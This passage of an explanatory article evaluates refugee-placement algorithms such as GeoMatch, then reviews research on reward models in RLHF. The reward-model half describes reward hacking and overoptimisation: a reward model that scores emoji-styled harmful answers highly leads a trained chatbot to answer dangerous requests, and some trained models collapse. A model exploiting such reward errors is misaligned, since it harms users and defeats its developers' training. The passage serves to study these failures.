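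Bastani and colleagues warn against using the table to choose a model. In other versions of the simulation, the LASSO model and honest forests had larger biases than the boosted trees, and bootstrap estimates from honest forests were sometimes far too high or too low. The simulation shows that the evaluation method reports gains when there are none, but Bastani and colleagues say it does not prove that the real placements are ineffective.

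The simulation probably exaggerates the inflation in the original GeoMatch estimate. Its model predicted a rise of around 60% when no gain was possible, and a model with the same errors should predict an even larger rise if locations really suit people differently. The original model predicted a rise of only 41%, so its errors were probably smaller. One possible reason is that GeoMatch places families, so some errors cancel when it combines the predictions for their members, whereas the simulation placed people one at a time.

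Smaller errors could still have produced the whole predicted gain. In the example with 43 identical towns, errors with a standard deviation of 0.064 are enough to produce a false gain of 14 points. Telling a real gain from a false one therefore requires the outcomes of real refugees.

### The re-analysis of real placements

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both teams before publishing their paper. The GeoMatch researchers began to estimate their gains without relying on the model and published the results in May 2026. Bansak and colleagues (2026) used the original models, predictions and placements for refugees who arrived between October 2015 and September 2016. They also used Bayesian additive regression trees to make new placements for everyone in the agency's 2016 data who was free to go anywhere.

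The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The observed employment rate was 33.7% in the original data and 34.2% in the newer data. "Offline" placement means assigning all arrivals together, while "online" placement means assigning people as they arrive.

| Version | Model-based | AIPW | IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
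| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Original, estimated probabilities | 13.2 | 11.0 (−1.2 to 23.1) | 13.0 (0.6 to 25.3) |
| Original, pooled and estimated | 12.5 | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) |
| Newer data, offline | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Newer, offline, pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
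| Newer, offline, estimated probabilities | 8.4 | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) |
| Newer data, online | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| Newer, online, pooled | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |
| Newer, online, estimated probabilities | 6.8 | 19.7 (0.4 to 39.0) | 17.8 (1.2 to 34.4) |

In the pooled versions, the researchers combined all locations that received less than 1% of arrivals into one group. The algorithm could send someone to this group, and a lottery then picked a location within it. Pooling reduced the number of very large weights. In the versions with estimated probabilities, the researchers allowed for the possibility that officers placed people using recorded facts about them. The other versions used each location's overall share of arrivals as its probability.

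The researchers also used a variant called AIPW-local. It replaces the assignment probability with the share of people recommended for a location whom the agency actually sent there. If the algorithm recommends a town for 40 people and two of them went there, each of the two gets a weight of 20. These estimates range from 8.0 to 14.7 points, and all their intervals lie above zero. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because if nobody went to a town as recommended, the model's predictions for that town remain uncorrected and the town adds nothing to the calculated variance.

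All the estimates are positive, and 13 of the 20 intervals in the table lie entirely above zero. The model-based estimate exceeds the AIPW estimate in only three of the ten versions. These results differ sharply from the simulation, where the model predicted a gain and the IPW estimates averaged zero. Bansak and colleagues (2026) conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results.

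### How much the re-analysis can establish

The intervals are too wide to support such a firm conclusion about the original estimate. With the original data, the IPW estimate is about as precise as an employment rate measured on 45 people. For the newer offline placements, the equivalent is about 70 people.

Subtracting the AIPW estimate from the model-based one gives an estimate of the inflation. In the original data this is 13.2 − 9.6 = 3.6 points, with an interval from about −10 to 18. The true gain could therefore be larger than the model predicted, or there could be no gain. But the interval excludes an inflation of 20 points, which the boosted trees produced in the simulation.

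The ten versions aren't ten separate confirmations, because they all use one agency's records, and the original and newer data overlap by nine months. Within each version, IPW and AIPW also depend on outcomes for the same matched people. If those people happened to do unusually well, both estimates would be too high.

Comparing the versions shows how much noise remains. Pooling small locations gives the algorithm fewer choices, so it should slightly reduce the true gain, but in the original data it raised the AIPW estimate from 9.6 to 14.6 points. Online placement has less information than offline placement, so it should do slightly worse, but its AIPW estimate is higher in every version of the newer data.

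The intervals also leave out some uncertainty. The researchers treat the arrivals, the fitted model and the new placements as fixed and account only for chance in the agency's past placements, so the intervals don't reflect the uncertainty from having a different group of refugees or a changed job market. They also calculate the variance as if each person were placed separately, although families moved together. Matches come in family groups, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

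Bansak and colleagues (2026) suspect that their models understate the differences between locations, which could offset the winner's curse. Their boosted trees take small steps, limit the size of each tree and use random subsamples of the data, all of which can pull predictions towards the average. Suppose a person's true chances are 0.50 in one town and 0.30 in another, but the model predicts 0.44 and 0.36. It picks the right town but predicts a gain of 0.04 over a coin toss, when the true gain is 0.10. This explanation fits the seven versions in which AIPW gave the higher estimate, but the researchers did not test it separately.

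Based on both studies, the algorithm's original placements would probably have raised employment. The gain could have been a few percentage points or more than 20, and it is unclear how far the original estimate was inflated. Good accuracy and calibration don't settle this, because the models in the simulation were also accurate and well calibrated, yet the entire gain they predicted was false. The evidence for a real gain comes from the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them.

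The re-analysis doesn't cover Annie MOORE, which uses another agency's data and a different kind of model. An IPW estimate for Annie MOORE, with 498 test cases and 20 locations, would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The predicted gain is about 10 points, so the test set is too small to confirm or reject it.

### Field trials

Bansak and colleagues (2018) wrote that their algorithm should ideally be tested in a randomised trial. Four months later, *Switzerland launches program to test AI for refugee integration* (2018) announced a test by the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration. In the double-blind trial that followed, optimised recommendations increased employment, which is the strongest evidence that matching refugees to locations by algorithm can work.

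Before the trial's results were published, Swiss officials were relying on predictions. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), updated in March 2024, quotes the justice minister, Beat Jans, as saying that ETH Zurich "predicts a significant increase in the employment rate". The trial supports the prediction that employment would rise. Testing the size of the predicted increase would require comparing the model's average prediction for people in the optimised group with the share of them who found work.

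The Swiss result may not carry over to the United States. Some Swiss matches are unusually easy to learn. For example, French-speaking African refugees benefit more from their French in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones. The American system also had more locations to choose from and aimed at employment after 90 days rather than after several years.

Other governments and agencies are testing GeoMatch. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* lists partners including Norway's integration directorate and several American resettlement agencies. An undated research page from the Immigration Policy Lab, which developed the tool, lists evidence of actual gains as a topic for future research.

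In the Netherlands, the agency that houses asylum seekers began a pilot in 2021 to match refugees with 35 labour market regions. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) say the project has been in a "trial phase" since 2025. They studied 35 documents obtained through freedom of information requests, including technical papers and an audit by Deloitte. They argue that the system puts the overall result ahead of each person's opportunities, risks discrimination by ethnicity, gender or marital status, and leaves refugees and reception officers less able to challenge a placement. These objections concern how the system treats individuals, so a higher average employment rate, even one confirmed by a trial, would not resolve them.

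## Reward models: held-out accuracy and what training against them produces

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. They first fit a *reward model*, which scores a response by how much people are likely to prefer it, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. They usually check the reward model by measuring its accuracy on human comparisons held out from its training, but training against a reward model that passes this check can still make the language model worse.

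### From human comparisons to a trained language model

Developers call the procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard version:

1. Train a language model on good responses written by people, so that it can follow instructions.
2. Sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Repeat this for many prompts.
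3. Fit a reward model that tends to give the preferred responses higher scores.
4. Adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model in step 1.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}.$$

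A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The fitted scores are those that make people's actual choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Even a perfect reward model would fall short of 100%, because people disagree about which response is better.

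The parts correspond to those of refugee placement:

| Refugee placement | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Person | Prompt |
| Town | Response |
| Outcome model | Reward model |
| Past placements and their outcomes | Past responses and people's choices between them |
| New placement policy | Trained language model |

Unlike AUC, ranking accuracy compares two responses to the same prompt, so it tests the differences that the policy relies on. If each person in the 43-town example could have tried two towns, this kind of test would have given the flawed model an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. But the held-out comparisons cover only responses from earlier language models, and training makes other responses more common.

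### Testing the trained model directly

A developer can sample new responses from the trained language model and ask people to judge them, so every prompt provides a relevant case. If people prefer the new model's responses to the old model's 55% of the time, about 800 judgements give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The refugee agency can't send last year's refugees to new towns, and with 43 towns it needed about 30,000 test cases to detect a gain of 5 percentage points.

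The main drawback is that the developer has to train the language model first. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), running the accuracy benchmark on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters took about eight minutes, while training a language model against one reward model took two days on 16 GPUs. A developer with dozens of candidate reward models would therefore like to choose among them by accuracy alone.

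In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against a fitted reward model and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training continued, the fitted model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts, however high its reward score.

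### When a low error guarantees a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a reward model's low error guarantees a good policy. If $J(\pi)$ is the true value of policy $\pi$, they define the regret of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ as

$$\text{Reg}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}.$$

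The best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. An estimate can be inflated without causing regret, as the 43-town example shows, but large regret requires large errors. A policy that maximises the predicted reward can fall short of the best policy by at most the overestimate of its own value plus the underestimate of the best policy's value.

Fluri and colleagues measure a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between predicted and true reward over the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. They call a distribution *safe* for an error limit $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$ if every reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

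The first result is that a training distribution is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$ if it gives every response to every prompt some probability. Suppose there is one prompt and rewards range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores a response above the best one when its true reward is lower by $L$, the model's errors on those two responses must total at least $L$. If every response makes up at least a share $d$ of the data, these errors add at least $dL$ to the average error. An average error below $dL$ therefore rules out a regret of $L$.

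With 1,000 equally common responses and a regret limit of 0.1, the error must be below 0.0001. Fluri and colleagues prove a general bound that is also proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and they show that it can't be improved by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A language model can produce so many different responses that the rarest have almost no probability, so no realistic test could confirm an error as low as the bound requires.

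### How a reward model can pass and still fail

The second result fixes the error limit, $\varepsilon$, in advance. A training distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and its responses have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in that distribution. To prove this, Fluri and colleagues construct a reward model that gives this policy's responses very high scores and is correct on all others. The errors affect so little of the data that the reward model stays within the error limit, but the bad policy has the highest predicted reward.

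Lukas Fluri illustrates the construction in an online summary with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model learns to penalise harmful answers, but its training data contain almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose such answers make up 0.1% of the responses to these requests. The true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, but the reward model gives the emoji answers 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, and getting every comparison with an emoji answer wrong would lower its ranking accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a language model that maximises the predicted reward will give a harmful emoji answer to every dangerous request, for a regret of 1 on those requests.

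Adding emoji answers to the training data would fix this case, but other styles could take their place. Suppose the error limit is 0.01 and there are 100 harmful styles with no responses in common. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one style must make up 1% or less. Fluri and colleagues prove that no training distribution is safe when a problem has this many separate bad policies.

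For policies trained without a penalty, a set of linear inequalities also gives an exact test of whether a distribution is safe. But computing the inequalities requires the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

### What a penalty for leaving the original model changes

In RLHF, the language model is trained to maximise the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

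Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the original model's. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, a small enough error guarantees less regret than the original model had, provided the original model isn't already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty.

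But they also prove that for any fixed error limit, some realistic training distributions remain unsafe. One of their theorems covers RLHF with comparisons between responses sampled from the original model. The guarantee fails if every prompt has a bad response that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

This is because the penalty limits small errors in the scores much better than large ones. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\tau}$. Suppose $\tau = 0.05$, a harmful response has an original probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores every other response 1. If it scores the harmful response 1.5, that response's probability rises to about 2%, and if it scores it 2, the probability rises to 99.8%. Yet if the harmful response has a true reward of 0, a score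 of 2 adds only 0.000002 to the reward model's average error.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model meets the error limit, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory would suggest, and that it is unclear how many real failures arise this way. He calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses.

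Real training may also never reach the policy with the highest penalised reward. A language model learns from the responses it samples, and one run in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 78,000. A response that started with a one-in-a-million probability would have had about an 8% chance of appearing even once if that probability had not changed. Shang and colleagues prove for a simplified language model that errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect training over a limited time. A single rare error is therefore less dangerous than in the worst case, although a long training run can gradually make similar responses more common.

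### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong comparison equally, but Shang and colleagues show that an error's effect depends on how training works. In *policy gradient* methods, the usual training for step 4, a response becomes more likely if its score is above the current average. In the simplest case, the push on each response equals its current probability times the difference between its score and the average.

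One of their examples has a best response worth 1, a mediocre response worth 0.8 and three bad responses worth −1 each. The language model starts with a probability of 0.05 for the best response, 0.50 for the mediocre one and 0.45 for the bad ones together, so the average reward is 0. With a perfectly accurate reward model, the initial push on each response is therefore its probability times its reward, which is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. The language model soon gives the mediocre response almost all the time, and takes a long time to switch to the best one.

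If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average falls to −0.90, so the push is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 on the best response and 0.50 × (−0.1) = −0.05 on the mediocre one. Training then shifts probability directly to the best response. The reward model is less accurate, since it no longer ranks the mediocre response above the bad ones, but it trains the language model faster.

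Other errors make little difference. If two responses both score below the average for the original language model's responses, training tends to make both less common, whichever is ranked higher. Shang and colleagues therefore propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scores below that average. Because the average depends on the language model, the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each one.

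### How well accuracy predicted the results of training

To compare the measures, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" rewards. The table gives the rank correlations, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the average increase in true reward.

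| Language model | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models and about equally well for the others. Choosing the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% of the largest possible gain for the bigger Llama model and 18% for the smaller one, while choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have selected the best reward model for both. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22% of the gain, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy.

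With only 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the individual differences are weak evidence. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns with another set of prompts, another source of true rewards and a GPT model as judge. They also gave more weight to comparisons between probable responses, but this did not help consistently.

One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, shows why accuracy isn't enough. It ranked 83% of the comparisons on the training prompts correctly, the sixth-highest score of the 13. Training OLMo against it produced a larger gain than training against any other reward model. But training the smaller Llama model against it reduced the true reward by 1.9, while each of the other 12 reward models increased it by between 0.35 and 0.46. The GPT judge preferred this trained Llama model's responses to the original model's less than 1% of the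 time, compared with about 70% or more for the others. Harm-aware accuracy was little help in spotting this problem, because it ranked the reward model in the middle.

### Benchmarks and different ways of using a reward model

Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicts performance well in *best-of-N sampling*, where an unchanged language model writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Across 113 reward models, each choosing from sets of 16 responses, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

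They then used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model family, with matching prompts | 50–69 | 48–54 | 60–61 |
| Three deliberately poor ones from the same family | 6–42 | 21–50 | 38–56 |
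| Three built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 55–56 | 55–56 |
| Two from the same family, with different training prompts | 66–67 | 49–50 | 57–59 |

The best-of-16 and PPO scores average different sets of tasks, so only scores within a column are comparable. The benchmark identified the very poor reward models. Among the rest, the three with the highest benchmark scores gave the best results with best-of-16 sampling and the worst with PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model using their own base model and prompts.

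One reason for the difference is that best-of-16 sampling makes a response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the original language model. By the earlier bound on bias, the reward model's average error on the chosen responses is therefore at most about 2.9 times its root mean squared error on the original model's responses. PPO has no such fixed limit. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but PPO training against two of them soon made the language model worse.

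Reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response can have the same problem. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When they used each to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

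Lai and colleagues trace the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons. In one example, a reward model chooses a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. The choice counts as correct, but training on such judgements rewards bullet points instead of sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

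Across the reward models tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of training. A stricter score, which also required sound reasons, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. However, only a handful of reward models were tested, and the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the answers matched them. The near-perfect correlations may not hold for a wider range of reward models.

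Benchmarks can predict training results better when they match the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a language model on prompts in several languages. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

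Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Some training methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and learn only from the score differences within the group. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model was highly accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same score to every response in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter version separated the responses more clearly and trained a better language model. The detailed check covered only eight groups of four responses, but it led the researchers to recommend choosing a reward model by the quality of the language model it trains.
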